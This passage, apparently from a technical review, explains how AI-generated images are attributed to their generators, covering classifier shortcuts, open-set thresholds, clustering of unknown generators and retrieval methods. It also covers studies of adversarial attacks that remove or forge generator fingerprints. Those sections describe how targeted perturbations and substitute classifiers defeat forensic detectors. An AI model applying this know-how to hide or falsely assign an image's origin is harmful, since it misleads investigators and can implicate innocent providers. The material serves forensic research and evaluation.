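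*Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests the most recent commercial models: GPT-Image-2.5, Google's Nano Banana 2.1, Grok Imagine 2.0 and Qwen-Image-3.0-Pro. A small network that used only 38 measurements of texture identified the right model 98.3% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. With four open models added to the list, accuracy was 97.3%. The test was small, with 157 training images and 40 test images per model. ResNet-50, which has to learn useful features from the pixels, scored only 69.6% on the four commercial models.

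These results show that current generators still leave distinguishable traces, at least in images taken directly from the service. Part of the trace may come from the service rather than the model. Peng and colleagues accessed two of the models through their developers' interfaces and two through the reseller Poe. Any difference in how these services process or compress files could help the classifier tell the models apart.

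### Recognising the subject or the file instead

The 90.4% result came from a test in which the training and test images showed the same ten kinds of subject. When Mou and colleagues trained each method on a single subject, such as cats, and tested it on the other nine, average accuracy fell to 45.6%. The best method in the first test dropped from 97.5% to 35.5%, while a method based on small patches of the image dropped from 93.8% to 69.9%.

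Having less training data may also have contributed to this drop, because training on one subject left each method with only about a ninth as many images. But that would not explain why the methods did better on subjects similar to the ones they were trained on. For example, ResNet-50 trained on cats did relatively well on dogs and wild animals. It had apparently learned what each generator's cats look like, in addition to any trace that is independent of the subject.

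Generators have recognizable visual styles. Peng and colleagues gave four open models identical prompts and had another AI model describe the background of each image. A simple classifier given only these descriptions identified the right generator up to 71.8% of the time. Images from FLUX.2 tended to have warm backgrounds, and those from Qwen-Image dark or green ones. Another classifier was right 84.7% of the time with images shrunk to four pixels.

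Because the prompts were the same, these habits come from the generators. But they are poor substitutes for a camera fingerprint, since a user can ask for a different background. They also carry over to new subjects less well than texture does. When Peng and colleagues switched from prompts naming single objects to prompts describing several things together, accuracy based on the objects' outlines fell from 59.5% to 46.7%, while accuracy based on texture fell only from 99.8% to 99.1%.

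Livne and colleagues tested what their classifier relies on by adding the fine detail from one generator's image to a real photograph, a plain grey field or another generator's image. The stronger the added detail, the more often the classifier attributed the image to the generator the detail came from. This still worked, although less well, when they cut the detail into blocks of eight by eight pixels and shuffled them. The classifier therefore relies mainly on fine local texture, as a fingerprinting method should, but a forger could exploit this by adding one generator's texture to another image.

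Classifiers can also use file format as a shortcut. Many datasets store real images as JPEGs of various sizes and generated ones as PNGs of a few fixed sizes, as *Fake or JPEG?* (2024) documents. PNG compression is lossless, so a classifier can recognise the real images by their JPEG artefacts. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) reports that this mismatch in GenImage, a widely used dataset, made one detector seem to improve when the images were compressed. PRISM also scored its 88.5% on GenImage, so part of that score may come from recognising JPEG compression in the real images.

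Image size can also reveal the generator. Mou and colleagues shrank all their images, which ranged from 384 to 1,920 pixels wide, to a width of 256. Shrinking images by different factors leaves different degrees of sharpness, which a classifier could learn to associate with particular generators.

### Longer lists and missing names

Accuracy on a list of four generators is a poor predictor of accuracy on a list of a thousand. Suppose the true generator has a 99.9% chance of outscoring any one rival, and that these comparisons are independent. It then ranks first 99.7% of the time on a list of four, 97.4% on a list of 27 and only 37% on a list of 1,000. In practice, the comparisons are not independent, and errors concentrate among related models. When Livne and colleagues extended a list from 17 to 27 generators by retraining only the network's final layer, accuracy on the original 17 fell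 from 95.8% to 93.3%.

The chance level is also one divided by the length of the list only when the classes are equal in size. If half of the images in a test are photographs, a classifier that always answers "photograph" is right half of the time. Ricco and colleagues note that GenImage's classes are severely imbalanced.

A longer list doesn't help if the true generator isn't on it. The softmax probabilities always add up to 100% across the listed sources, and they depend only on the differences between the scores. In the example with scores of 6 and 3, the first source got 95%. An image that scores 1 and −2 also gives 95%, although it matches both sources worse. A high probability therefore only means that one listed source fits much better than the others.

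Peng and colleagues tested this by leaving out one of their four open models during training. The classifier then assigned 93% of images from the missing model, HiDream, to FLUX.2. When a classifier trained on all four models was given 10,000 real photographs, it assigned FLUX.2 an average probability of 89%. Such errors don't cancel out over many images. An analyst who ran the first classifier on a hundred HiDream images would find over ninety apparent matches to FLUX.2.

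An investigator usually can't know what share of the images in circulation comes from listed generators. If half do, a classifier with 98.9% closed-set accuracy identifies the right generator for about 49% of all images. It wrongly attributes every image in the other half to a listed generator.

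## Generators that are not on the list

The simplest way to let a classifier reject images from unlisted generators is to set a threshold on its confidence. If the best match on the list scores below the threshold, the classifier labels the image unknown. Camera analysts do much the same with PCE, but they have a good way of choosing the threshold, which researchers working on generators lack.

### Where to set the threshold

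Camera analysts set the threshold for a match using a sample of other cameras, which can represent the rest because sensor flaws are random. No sample of generators can do the same, because developers fine-tune new models from old ones and reuse each other's decoders. An unlisted generator may therefore be nearly identical to a listed one or have nothing in common with it. The set of unlisted generators also changes with every release, so a false alarm rate measured on last year's may not hold for this year's.

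Researchers tend to set the threshold using only images from the listed generators. Livne and colleagues trained their patch classifier on 17 of 27 generators and set the threshold so that it accepted 95% of images from those 17. They tested it on the other ten and repeated the experiment with five random splits. This procedure fixes at 5% the share of images from listed generators that are wrongly rejected, but it doesn't limit how many images from unlisted generators are wrongly accepted.

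| Generator left off the list | Images rejected as unknown |
| --- | --- |
| Imagen 4 | 99% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 96% |
| Flux 1.1 Pro | 84% |
| GPT Image 1 | 77% |
| Midjourney 7 | 69% |
| Flux.1 Dev | 49% |
| SDXL | 41% |
| SDXL Juggernaut | 18% |
| Grok 2 | 13% |
| DALL·E 3 | 3% |
| Midjourney 6 | 3% |

Averaged over all five splits, the classifier rejected about 52% of images from unlisted generators and attributed the other 48% to a listed one. By comparison, at the Flickr false alarm rate, comparing 10,000 pictures with 17 wrong cameras would produce about four false matches. If half of the images an investigator sees come from unlisted generators, then out of 200 images the classifier would name a generator for 95 of the 100 from listed generators and 48 of the 100 from unlisted ones. About a third of those 143 names would be wrong, even if the classifier never confused two listed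 generators.

Many of the rejection rates were low because the unlisted generator was closely related to a listed one. Fine-tuned versions of SDXL were among the hardest to reject, at 8% to 37%, because the classifier confidently assigned them to a related model on the list. Midjourney 6, which was not on the list, was similarly related to Midjourney 7, which was.

DALL·E 3 is more puzzling, because its images are easy to tell apart from others. When Livne and colleagues grouped images from ten unlisted generators by the network's internal features, without labels, the DALL·E 3 images formed a clean, separate group. The features evidently captured what is distinctive about these images, but the network's confidence did not reflect this distinctiveness. One likely reason is that softmax probabilities can be high even when every listed source is a poor match.

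Infantino, Schiavella and Amerini (2026), in *Face-trace*, use a score that takes the overall level into account. If $l_k$ is the classifier's score for source $k$, the "energy" of an image is

$$E = -\log \sum_k e^{l_k}$$

and a low energy means that at least one source matches well. Scores of 6 and 3 give the same softmax probabilities as scores of 1 and −2, but their energies are −6.05 and −1.05, so a threshold between those values would accept the first image and reject the second. In practice the gain was small. With ten known face generators, ten unknown ones and a threshold that again allowed about 5% missed detections, the energy score rejected 48.0% of images from the unknown generators. The softmax score rejected 44.1%.

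### Turning rejected images into new classes

In 2021, most attribution research still assumed a fixed list of GANs. *Towards Discovery and Attribution of Open-world GAN Generated Images* (Girish, Suri and colleagues, 2021) describes a system designed to extend its own list. The researchers started with 12 labelled sources: four collections of real photographs and eight GANs trained on them. They gave the system a large unlabelled collection with new images from those sources and from eight other GANs.

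The system works in rounds:

1. It trains a neural network to tell the known sources apart.
2. It compares each unlabelled image with every known source and rejects those that are too far from all of them.
3. It sorts the rejected images into 500 clusters. This is deliberately far too many, because small clusters are more likely to contain images from only one source.
4. It merges clusters that are each other's nearest neighbours.
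5. For each cluster, it trains a simple classifier to separate the cluster from everything else. Images that this classifier places outside their own cluster go back to the unsorted pile, as do whole clusters that are too mixed or have fewer than 100 images.
6. It treats the remaining clusters as new sources and starts again.

The second step measures distance by the order of numbers rather than their size. The network reduces each image to 128 numbers, and the system records which number is larger in each of 2,048 random pairs. The distance between two images is the number of pairs on which they disagree. With only three numbers per image, (3, 1, 0) and (6, 2, 1) would have distance 0 because every pair is in the same order, while (3, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 0) would have distance 1 because only the first two numbers change order. The system rejects an image if its average distance to each source's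 images exceeds that source's threshold. It sets each threshold at a high percentile of the distances within that source, so here too the thresholds come only from sources the system already has.

| Round | Images in a cluster | Average purity | Sources found, out of 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 72.5% | 0.772 | 16 |
| 2 | 88.8% | 0.853 | 20 |
| 3 | 92.3% | 0.861 | 20 |
| 4 | 93.7% | 0.861 | 20 |

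Purity measures how much each cluster consists of images from a single source. The system had found all eight new GANs by the second round, but it ended with 209 clusters for 20 sources, so an analyst without the labels could not have told how many generators there were. Purity also tends to rise with the number of clusters. A much simpler method, which trained one classifier and clustered its features once, reached a purity of 0.840 with the same number of clusters.

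The rejection step caught 99.87% of images from the unseen GANs, partly because Girish and colleagues chose a strict threshold, which also rejected 13% of images from known sources. A strict threshold is sensible for their system because later steps can correct a mistaken rejection but not a mistaken acceptance. Retraining probably helped too. In a version with smaller images, the rejection rate for unseen GANs rose from 89% in the first round to 99% in the fourth, by which time the network had trained on clusters of the unfamiliar images. Two of the eight "unseen" GANs, ProGAN and MMDGAN, used designs that were already on the list but were trained on different photographs.

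The system needs some labelled GANs to begin with. When Girish and colleagues started it with only real photographs, it found eight of 12 sources with a purity of 0.497. With one labelled GAN per collection of photographs, it found 11 with a purity of 0.897. They also simulated new GANs arriving in order of publication, with three added in the third round and three more in the fifth. Purity fell from 0.916 to 0.805 after the first addition and stayed there in the next round. It fell to 0.731 after the second addition, then rose to 0.802 a round later. By the end, the system had found 22 of the 23 sources.

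The main limitation for an investigator is the number of images this requires. The unlabelled collection contained thousands of images from each source, and a group needed at least 100 to become a new class. A single image can only join an existing cluster or remain unassigned.

*Unknown Aware AI-Generated Content Attribution* (2026) reports that the GANs of 2021 were also easier to tell apart than current diffusion models and commercial services. Newer systems in the same tradition nevertheless do quite well on untouched images. Infantino and colleagues clustered the images that their energy score had rejected and got ten clusters for ten unknown generators, with a purity of 88%. The errors came from splitting one generator into two clusters and merging two others into one.

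*EchoTrace* (Giusti, Guarnera and Battiato, 2026) groups images by generator without using labels, much as camera analysts can group photographs by sensor noise without having the cameras. It predicts small parts of a compressed image from their surroundings, keeps the prediction errors as a kind of noise residual, and groups images with similar residuals. On sets of 100 faces from ten generators, it estimated an average of 9.4 generators for one group of ten and 9.7 for another. About 60% of each generator's images landed in a cluster where that generator had the majority. When a set contained only two generators, though, it estimated 4.5 and 3.6, so it had split images from the same generator into separate clusters. It made the opposite error with closely related generators, merging three versions of StyleGAN into one cluster.

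Ordinary editing also made the groups much less accurate. Giusti and colleagues applied up to three random edits to each image, such as compression, cropping or blurring. They scored the grouping with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect grouping and about 0 for a random one. For ten recent diffusion services, the index fell from 0.55 on untouched images to 0.31 after one edit and 0.08 after three.

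### Registering a generator from a few images

An analyst who knows about a new generator and has access to it can make some images with it and add it to the list, without waiting for a cluster to form. An ordinary classifier then needs retraining, although retraining only the last layer may be enough. When Livne and colleagues added ten generators this way, the network identified them correctly 85.1% of the time.

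Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution as Retrieval*, treat the task as a search instead. Their method, LIDA, keeps a database with a few images from each generator. It finds the stored image most similar to the one in question and reports that image's generator.

LIDA compares images by their least significant binary digits. A colour value $x$ from 0 to 255 takes eight binary digits, or bits:

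$$x = \sum_{k=0}^{7} 2^k b_k$$

The first five digits, $b_7$ to $b_3$, carry most of the visible picture, while the last three, $b_2$, $b_1$ and $b_0$, can change the value by at most 7. LIDA discards the first five and sets the value to 0 if the last three are all zero, and to 255 otherwise. For example, 200 is 11001000 in binary and becomes 0, while 201 is 11001001 and becomes 255. LIDA therefore marks the values that are divisible by eight, separately for red, green and blue.

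Like the camera analyst's denoising filter, this removes most of the scene, but it reacts very differently to small changes. Making every pixel one step brighter would not change a camera-style noise residual, because the denoised copy would brighten by the same amount. In LIDA's version, every 0 would turn into 255, and 0s would appear at a different set of pixels. LIDA's robustness tests covered only blur and JPEG compression, so how much this would reduce its accuracy is unknown.

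A neural network then converts these black-and-white patterns into features. It first learns to recognise objects in the patterns of ordinary photographs, which requires no generated images but may also teach it to use any outlines that survive in the last three digits. A short second stage trains it on the database itself, partly by minimising

$$\sum_i \lVert f_i - c_{y_i}\rVert^2$$

where $f_i$ is the feature vector of stored image $i$ and $c_{y_i}$ is the centre of its generator's images. This pulls images from one generator together. Another term separates generated images from real ones. An analyst can add a generator without repeating the second stage, but the stage improves the search considerably.

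The table shows how often LIDA's top match came from the right source. Both datasets count real photographs as one source.

| Stored images per source | GenImage, 9 sources | WildFake, 11 sources |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40.4% | 50.6% |
| 5 | 54.1% | 55.4% |
| 10 | 54.0% | 62.3% |
| Random guessing | 11.1% | 9.1% |

This result is impressive for a single reference image, given that Marra and colleagues averaged hundreds of residuals per GAN. But these are averages, and accuracy varied widely between generators. With ten stored images per source, LIDA identified 98.5% of images from BigGAN, 23.6% from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 13.1% from Wukong, which is barely better than guessing. Livne and colleagues tested their own network on GenImage and also found most errors among Wukong and the two versions of Stable Diffusion. Their network reached about 72% accuracy with ten images per source.

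The WildFake results are less useful to an investigator than they look, because Wang and colleagues merged DALL-E, Imagen, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney into one source after noticing that some models leave similar noise. Correctly attributing an image to that source doesn't identify which of the four made it.

LIDA also does much worse on longer lists of newer generators. When Livne and colleagues gave it their full training set as its database, it identified the correct generator for 24.0% of images on a list of 25 generators and 17.7% on a list of 27. Their own classifier identified at least 95% on both lists.

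Wang and colleagues report that LIDA still works well after JPEG compression, but they tested only quality 85 and above, which is fairly light compression. Blur affects LIDA more because it changes the last digits directly. They say LIDA's features still preserve more of the generator's noise in blurred images than ordinary colour features do in untouched ones. That is a low standard, because the ordinary features identified the right source in GenImage only 17% to 21% of the time.

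Wang and colleagues call their approach "inherently open-set friendly", meaning that new generators are easy to add. But the search always returns the nearest stored image, so an image from an unregistered generator is attributed to a registered one. They set a similarity threshold to separate real images from generated ones, and another such threshold could in principle reject images from unregistered generators. They did not test one, and it would raise the same problem of choosing which unregistered generators to calibrate it on.

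### What "unknown" can mean

A rejection only means that the image did not look enough like the listed sources. *Proto-LeakNet* (2025), another attribution method for faces, uses "unknown" in this sense and states that the label does not identify the unseen generator. The image may come from a new generator, or from a listed one after someone has compressed, cropped or filtered it, or deliberately erased the fingerprint. If the list contains only generators, the image may also be a photograph.

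Investigators usually don't have the numbers they need to work out how likely each explanation is. Suppose that 1,000 images include 700 untouched ones from listed generators, 200 edited ones from listed generators and 100 from new generators. If the detector rejects 5%, 50% and 52% of these groups, respectively, it will return "unknown" for 187 images, of which only 52 (28%) come from new generators.

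The 50% is a guess, because none of the open-set studies above measured it. Livne and colleagues tested rejection on unaltered images. They tested compression and blur only with a closed list. Infantino and colleagues edited images from the unknown generators but not from the known ones.

Clustering is the most promising way to separate the explanations, since a new generator should produce many images with the same trace. Infantino and colleagues built a version of their system that receives rejected images gradually and identifies a new generator only after at least 300 similar images have accumulated. It found all three generators they had held back for this test. About 95% of the images from known generators that the system had wrongly rejected stayed unassigned, as they should. However, there were probably only about 160 such wrongly rejected images, too few to form a new cluster even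 if they had all looked alike.

Editing can also make images appear to come from new generators. Infantino and colleagues clustered unedited images from their ten unknown generators and got nine clusters. After a single random edit to each image, they got 14, so counting clusters would have overestimated the number of generators. Purity fell from 89% to 47%. With only one image, no method in these studies can distinguish a new generator from an edited image or an erased fingerprint.

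This ambiguity helps an attacker who wants to hide the source. If the detector has a threshold, removal only has to make the image look unfamiliar, whereas on a closed list it has to make a wrong generator score higher than the right one. For example, an image might score 6 for its true source and 3 for the only other generator on the list. To change the answer on a closed list, the attacker has to close that gap of 3. If the detector also requires an energy of −5 or lower, reducing the first score from 6 to 4.8 is enough, because the energy rises to −4.95 and the detector answers "unknown" even though the true source is still the best match.

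Adding a threshold to a classifier can never make removal harder. If the attack has produced a wrong name, the classifier returns either that name or "unknown", and the true source stays hidden in both cases. Some attacked images that the classifier would still have named correctly also become "unknown". The threshold does protect other providers from false accusations. Yao and Juarez note that removal on a closed list typically ends in a low-confidence attribution to the wrong model, and a threshold would turn many of these attributions into "unknown". A forger must also get the target source's score above the threshold, not just above the scores of the other sources on the list.

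These consequences follow from how thresholds work, but none of the studies above measured their size. Girish and colleagues and Wang and colleagues did not test an attacker who adapts to the detector, and Infantino, Giusti and their colleagues applied only random edits. Livne and colleagues say their classifier's resistance to such an attacker is untested and call this "a consequential open task". Yao and Juarez tested active attackers, but on a closed list of 12 generators where "unknown" was not a possible answer.

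## Fourteen attribution methods tested against removal and forgery

Before 2025, most tests of whether attribution survives attack used ordinary edits such as blur or compression. A few researchers had designed attacks on particular detectors, but only to remove fingerprints, not to forge them. *Smudged Fingerprints*, a December 2025 study by Yao and Juarez of the University of Edinburgh, tested 14 published attribution methods against the same set of attacks. The IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning accepted it for its March 2026 meeting. The university calls it the largest evaluation of such techniques to date.

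### The generators and the methods

The test images came from six GANs, three diffusion models and three variational autoencoders (VAEs). A VAE learns to compress pictures and can then decode random codes into new ones. All 12 generators were trained on the same collection of Flickr portraits and produced faces of 256 by 256 pixels. The methods therefore couldn't identify a generator by the subject of its images, something that may have happened in the 2018 study of GAN fingerprints.

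Some of the 14 methods count colours or pairs of pixel values, some analyse frequencies, and some use features that a neural network has learned. Yao and Juarez divided each method into an extractor, which turns an image into a set of numbers, and a classifier, which uses those numbers to name a generator. They took the extractors from the original publications and generally used the same small neural network as the classifier, trained on 1,000 images per generator, so differences in the results come mainly from the extractors.

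Accuracy on unaltered images ranged from 24% to 98%, compared with 8% for guessing. Some of the low scores are unsurprising, because those methods were designed only to tell generated images from real ones.

The study labels each method by its first author and year, and three of them show how much the results vary. Wang20 is a ResNet-50 image classifier. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained it to tell real photographs from the images of a single GAN, and found that it also recognised images from many other generators (*CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*). Yao and Juarez retrained it to name the generator.

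Marra19a uses the noise residual, as Marra and colleagues did when they applied the camera method to GANs. However, Yao and Juarez trained a classifier on the whole residual of each image to distinguish the 12 generators, rather than averaging residuals into a fingerprint and correlating new images with it.

Dzanic20 describes how quickly an image's finest detail fades. Dzanic, Shah and Witherden (2019), in *Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies in Deep Network Generated Images*, measured the average strength $c$ of each frequency $k$ and fitted a power law to the highest ones:

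$$c(k) \approx b_1\left(\frac{k}{k_T}\right)^{b_2}$$

Here $k$ runs up to 1, the highest frequency in the image. The fit starts at $k_T$, where the strength is $b_1$, and $b_2$ is the rate of decay. In large photographs of faces, $b_2$ was about −4 just above $k_T = 0.75$. At that rate, the strength would fall to 32% of its starting value by $k = 1$. For most of the generators, the decay was slower than $b_2 = -1$, which would leave at least 75% of the starting value. The Edinburgh version of the method uses three numbers per image.

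### What the attacker knows

Yao and Juarez tested the three kinds of attacker introduced earlier: one with white-box access, one who knows only which generators are on the list and attacks a substitute classifier, and one who knows nothing about the detector. White-box attacks are hard to compute for methods that count pixel values, because a count jumps from one whole number to the next. For these methods, they replaced the extractor with a smooth approximation or trained a neural network to imitate it.

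Yao and Juarez tried four mild edits that an attacker could make without knowing anything about the detector: faint noise, slight blur, JPEG compression at quality 95, and shrinking the image to 90% before enlarging it again.

The strongest attackers in the study had access to the detector, and none of the attacks used the inner workings of an image generator. A company therefore can't protect its fingerprint by keeping its model secret if attackers can obtain images from it. The university's statement incorrectly describes the strongest attackers as having full access to the generator's inner workings.

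All the altered images stayed within the quality limits described earlier. Yao and Juarez also looked at a selection and found the changes imperceptible, but they don't report a test with independent viewers.

The researchers took 100 images from each generator and attacked those that the method had attributed correctly. They tried each calculated attack with six step sizes and counted it as a success if any of them worked. This makes the substitute attack look somewhat stronger than it would be in practice, because an attacker who can't query the real detector doesn't know which of the six altered images would fool it.

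### Why a targeted change beats random noise

The advantage of knowing the detector is easiest to see in a simplified detector. Suppose the true source's lead over its closest rival is a weighted sum of the pixel values:

$$m(x) = b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i$$

A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has $n = 256 \times 256 \times 3 = 196{,}608$ values. The attacker may change each of them by at most $\varepsilon$. An attacker who knows the weights lowers every value with a positive weight and raises every value with a negative one. All the small effects then add up, and the lead falls by

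$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

Random noise of the same size moves each value up or down by $\varepsilon$ at the toss of a coin. Most of the effects cancel, and the lead typically changes by only

$$\varepsilon \sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If the weights follow a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, the targeted change moves the lead about 354 times as far as the noise does, a ratio of $\sqrt{2n/\pi}$. If all weights are equally large, the ratio is $\sqrt{n}$, or 443. It is smaller if a few pixels have most of the weight.

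For example, suppose the weights have an average size of 0.001 and the true source leads by 3 points. Within the study's limit of 0.025, a targeted change can lower the lead by 4.9 points, enough to put another source ahead. Noise of the same size would typically change the lead by 0.014 points.

The argument comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). The detector adds up the attacker's faint changes, just as adding up faint contributions from millions of pixels makes a camera fingerprint detectable.

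The example also shows why a substitute can be good enough. Suppose all weights are equally large and the substitute has the right sign for 60% of them. The wrong signs cancel part of the effect, leaving a fifth of the full change, which is still 89 times the effect of noise. Even with 51% of the signs right, the attack would have about nine times the effect of noise. Neural networks that learn the same task tend to share weaknesses. Goodfellow and colleagues note that classifiers with different designs often misclassify the same altered image.

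Real detectors are more complicated than this. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports significant non-linear behaviour even within a very small distance of an image, and more in the direction of an attack than in a random direction. Attackers therefore usually take many small steps and recalculate the direction after each one. The factor of 354 illustrates the advantage but doesn't predict its size for any particular detector.

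### Removal

Attackers with knowledge of the detector removed the fingerprint more than 80% of the time against 11 of the 14 methods. The substitute attack succeeded more than half of the time against nine. Against six methods, at least one of the four ordinary edits removed the fingerprint from more than half of the images. In the University of Edinburgh statement, Yao called the effect of everyday edits "a real wake-up call".

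The table gives the results for the three methods described above. Where Yao and Juarez tried more than one white-box attack, it shows the most successful one.

| Method | Accuracy on unaltered images | Removal, detector known | Removal, substitute | Removal, ordinary edits | Forgery, detector known | Forgery, substitute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wang20 | 98.5% | 100% | 78.2% | 0.7–49.0% | 99.6% | 5.7% |
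| Marra19a | 66.7% | 100% | 9.6% | 1.7–13.5% | 97.9% | 0.5% |
| Dzanic20 | 79.0% | 99.1% | 99.8% | 40.3–98.6% | 25.5% | 25.5% |

Faint noise changed Wang20's answer for only 0.7% of images, while the white-box attack's targeted changes altered it for all of them. Judging by PSNR, the noise was also weaker, typically changing a pixel by about two brightness steps, compared with more than four for the attack. That difference in strength can't account for most of the difference in results.

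The results for blur, compression and resizing are less certain for Wang20. These edits removed the fingerprint from an average of 34% to 49% of images, but the standard deviations between training runs were 44 to 57 percentage points, so the edits must have ruined attribution in some runs and hardly affected it in others. When Yao and Juarez tested the method again for their paper on SPRINT, the averages were similar and the results varied much less between runs.

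Dzanic20 did worst. Resizing alone removed 98.6% of its correct attributions, and blur removed 90.6%. Both edits weaken the highest frequencies most, which changes the decay rate that the method measures. Dzanic and colleagues had already seen signs of this in 2019. Their original test separated real from generated images with 99.2% accuracy at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, but JPEG compression at quality 85 reduced this to 83.9%. At 256 by 256 pixels, accuracy was 88.8% even before compression.

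Marra19a, the method closest to PRNU analysis, was much harder to attack without knowing the detector. The substitute attack removed fewer than 10% of its correct attributions, and blur, the most effective ordinary edit, removed 13.5%. Yao and Juarez suggest that an attacker who doesn't know the method struggles to eliminate the structure in the residual. A substitute trained on whole images probably also relies on other features, so attacking it leaves much of the residual intact. But once the attacker had a good approximation of the denoising step, removal worked every time. Camera fingerprints likewise survive ordinary denoising much better than subtraction of a good estimate of the fingerprint.

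Song24-RGB, a 2024 forerunner of Song and Itti's method, was even more resistant. It measures how an image's pixel values differ from those of similar real images. The substitute attack succeeded against it 2.3% of the time, and no ordinary edit succeeded more than 1.2% of the time. Yao and Juarez think this is because the attacks are only allowed to change each pixel value slightly, which is rarely enough to move an image away from others by the same generator. But white-box removal succeeded against this method too, 91% of the time.

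Not every attacker without access to the detector has such a low success rate. In *Untraceable DeepFakes via Traceable Fingerprint Elimination*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report erasing generator fingerprints without any knowledge of the detector.

### How many images remain traceable

Multiplying a method's accuracy by the share of attacks that fail gives a rough estimate of how many images remain traceable. If everyone who made an image used the substitute attack, Wang20 would still attribute 21% of images correctly. Marra19a would attribute 60% correctly, or 58% if everyone used blur instead. Under the substitute attack, Marra19a would therefore trace nearly three times as many images as Wang20, even though it was wrong on about a third of the untouched images and Wang20 was almost always right. If attackers had full knowledge of the detector, both methods would fall to zero.

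The white-box attack succeeded only 31% of the time against Song24-Freq, a version of Song24-RGB that compares frequencies, apparently because the network trained to imitate its extractor imitated it poorly. The simpler substitute attack, which doesn't require knowledge of the detector, succeeded 71% of the time. An attacker who has the detector can use this attack instead, so the method's resistance to the white-box attack provides little protection.

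If each method faced the removal attack that works best against it, Song24-Freq would still correctly attribute about 25% of all images, the highest share among the 14 methods. The next best would correctly attribute about 14%.

### Why forgery is harder

Let $s_j$ be the score of generator $j$, let $y$ be the true source, and let $t$ be the one the attacker wants to blame. Removal and forgery succeed if, respectively,

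$$\max_{j \neq y} s_j > s_y \qquad \text{and} \qquad s_t > \max_{j \neq t} s_j$$

Suppose the true source scores 6 and the other generators score 5, 3 and 1. For removal, the attacker only has to close the gap of 1 between the true source and the next-highest score. To get the image attributed to the generator that scores 1, the attacker has to close a gap of 5 and also make that generator outscore the other two. Yao and Juarez chose the target at random for each image, so it was often one of the lower-scoring generators.

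With only two candidates, there is one wrong answer, so both conditions become $s_t > s_y$ and any successful removal is also a successful forgery. This applies to a detector that only decides between "real" and "AI-made".

White-box forgery succeeded more than half the time against six methods, and at least 97% of the time against four of those six. Its success rate against the other eight never exceeded 26%. The substitute attack's highest success rate was 26%, against Dzanic20.

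Some of the successes with a substitute could be accidental. If an attack pushed images to a random wrong generator, one in 11 removals would hit the target. For Wang20, that would be about 7% of images. The measured forgery rate was 5.7%, so there is no sign that the attack can steer an image to a chosen generator. Dzanic20's rate of 25.5% is nearly three times the 9% expected by chance. This may be because the method uses only three numbers per image, which leaves little distance between generators.

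Forgery becomes much easier when the candidate generators are closely related. In *SPRINT*, Yao and Juarez repeated the attacks on seven of the 14 methods, allowing twice as much change per pixel. On the same 12 generators, the substitute attack forged the chosen source 6.1% of the time against Wang20. They then used six versions of StyleGAN2 that differed only in the number of training images and in how the developers varied those images during training. Wang20 was still 98.4% accurate, but the substitute attack forged the chosen source 54.4% of the time. Random misattribution among six candidates would have produced about 17%, so having fewer candidates explains only part of the increase.

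An attacker without access to the detector might therefore be able to get an image attributed to the wrong version of a model, even if getting it attributed to a different company is difficult. That would defeat an audit that checks whether a provider is serving the version it claims.

Yao and Juarez found that generators whose fingerprints were harder to remove tended to be easier to forge. Diffusion models and VAEs were more often in this group, while GANs showed the opposite pattern. Yao and Juarez suggest that some fingerprints occupy an isolated region of feature space, so an attacker can easily move an image out of the region but has difficulty moving another image into it. The pattern holds only on average, and which generator was most vulnerable depended strongly on the method.

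### Accuracy and vulnerability

Yao and Juarez describe a trade-off in which more accurate methods tended to be less robust to attack. Their averages support this for the substitute attack, with a correlation of 0.76 between a method's accuracy and the success rate of removal. The correlation is only 0.25 for the best white-box attack, partly because the success rate was close to 100% for so many methods that it varied little.

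We should expect some link between a detector's accuracy and its vulnerability to removal, because a poor detector can be hard to fool. A detector that gave every image the same label would be right 8% of the time, and no removal attack could succeed against it. McCloskey18, which uses the share of overexposed and underexposed pixels, was right about only 24% of unaltered images. The substitute attack removed just 13% of those correct answers, but that doesn't make McCloskey18 a good detector.

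The link also disappears among the nine methods that were more than 75% accurate. Their correlation for the substitute attack is −0.28, which means little with so few methods. The overall correlation comes from the gap between these nine, which all lost more than half of their correct attributions, and the five less accurate methods, which lost at most 35%. Two of those five, Marra19a and Song24-RGB, were accurate enough for their resistance to matter.

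The secret-key detector that Yao and Juarez propose in *SPRINT* was both accurate and hard to attack in their tests, so accuracy doesn't necessarily make a method fragile. They also write that clean accuracy is "not correlated with robustness". The accurate methods that were fragile probably were so because they use whatever features best separate the generators, and a substitute trained on the same generators' images learns much the same features. A method that measures something less obvious is less accurate but shares fewer weaknesses with the substitute.

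The resistance of Marra19a still needs confirmation, because the repeat tests did not include it. In those tests, even with twice the permitted change per pixel, the substitute attack removed only about 3% of Song24-RGB's correct attributions, both on the 12 generators and on the six versions of StyleGAN2.

### Other pictures and longer lists

All 12 generators make small pictures of faces, and none is a commercial text-to-image service. The effect of higher resolution is hard to predict. In the simplified detector, the advantage of a targeted change over noise grows with the square root of the number of pixel values, so it would be four times as large at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels as at 256 by 256. But a larger picture contains more evidence of its source, which could give the true generator a larger lead over the others.

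The closed list also affects the success rates. If the detector could also answer "unknown", removal would probably succeed at least as often and forgery less often. A realistic list would contain many fine-tuned versions of the same models, and the StyleGAN2 results suggest that forgery between those could be easy.

*Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?* (Yao, 2026) extended the tests to pictures of everyday scenes. The images were real photographs and outputs from two text-to-image models, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. The detector used CLIP, a network that relates images to text, and the attacker could see the detector's scores. Changing each pixel value by no more than two steps out of 255 made every tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 image pass as SDXL, and 89% of the tested SDXL images pass as Stable Diffusion 1.5.

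This detector was only 52% accurate on the three sources, so Yao also trained one that was 87% accurate. Attacks on it with the same small changes still succeeded at least 97% of the time, whichever source they started from and whichever they imitated. Adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data, helped only a little. It reduced the lowest success rate to 90%, but with changes of up to eight steps, that rate rose to 100%.

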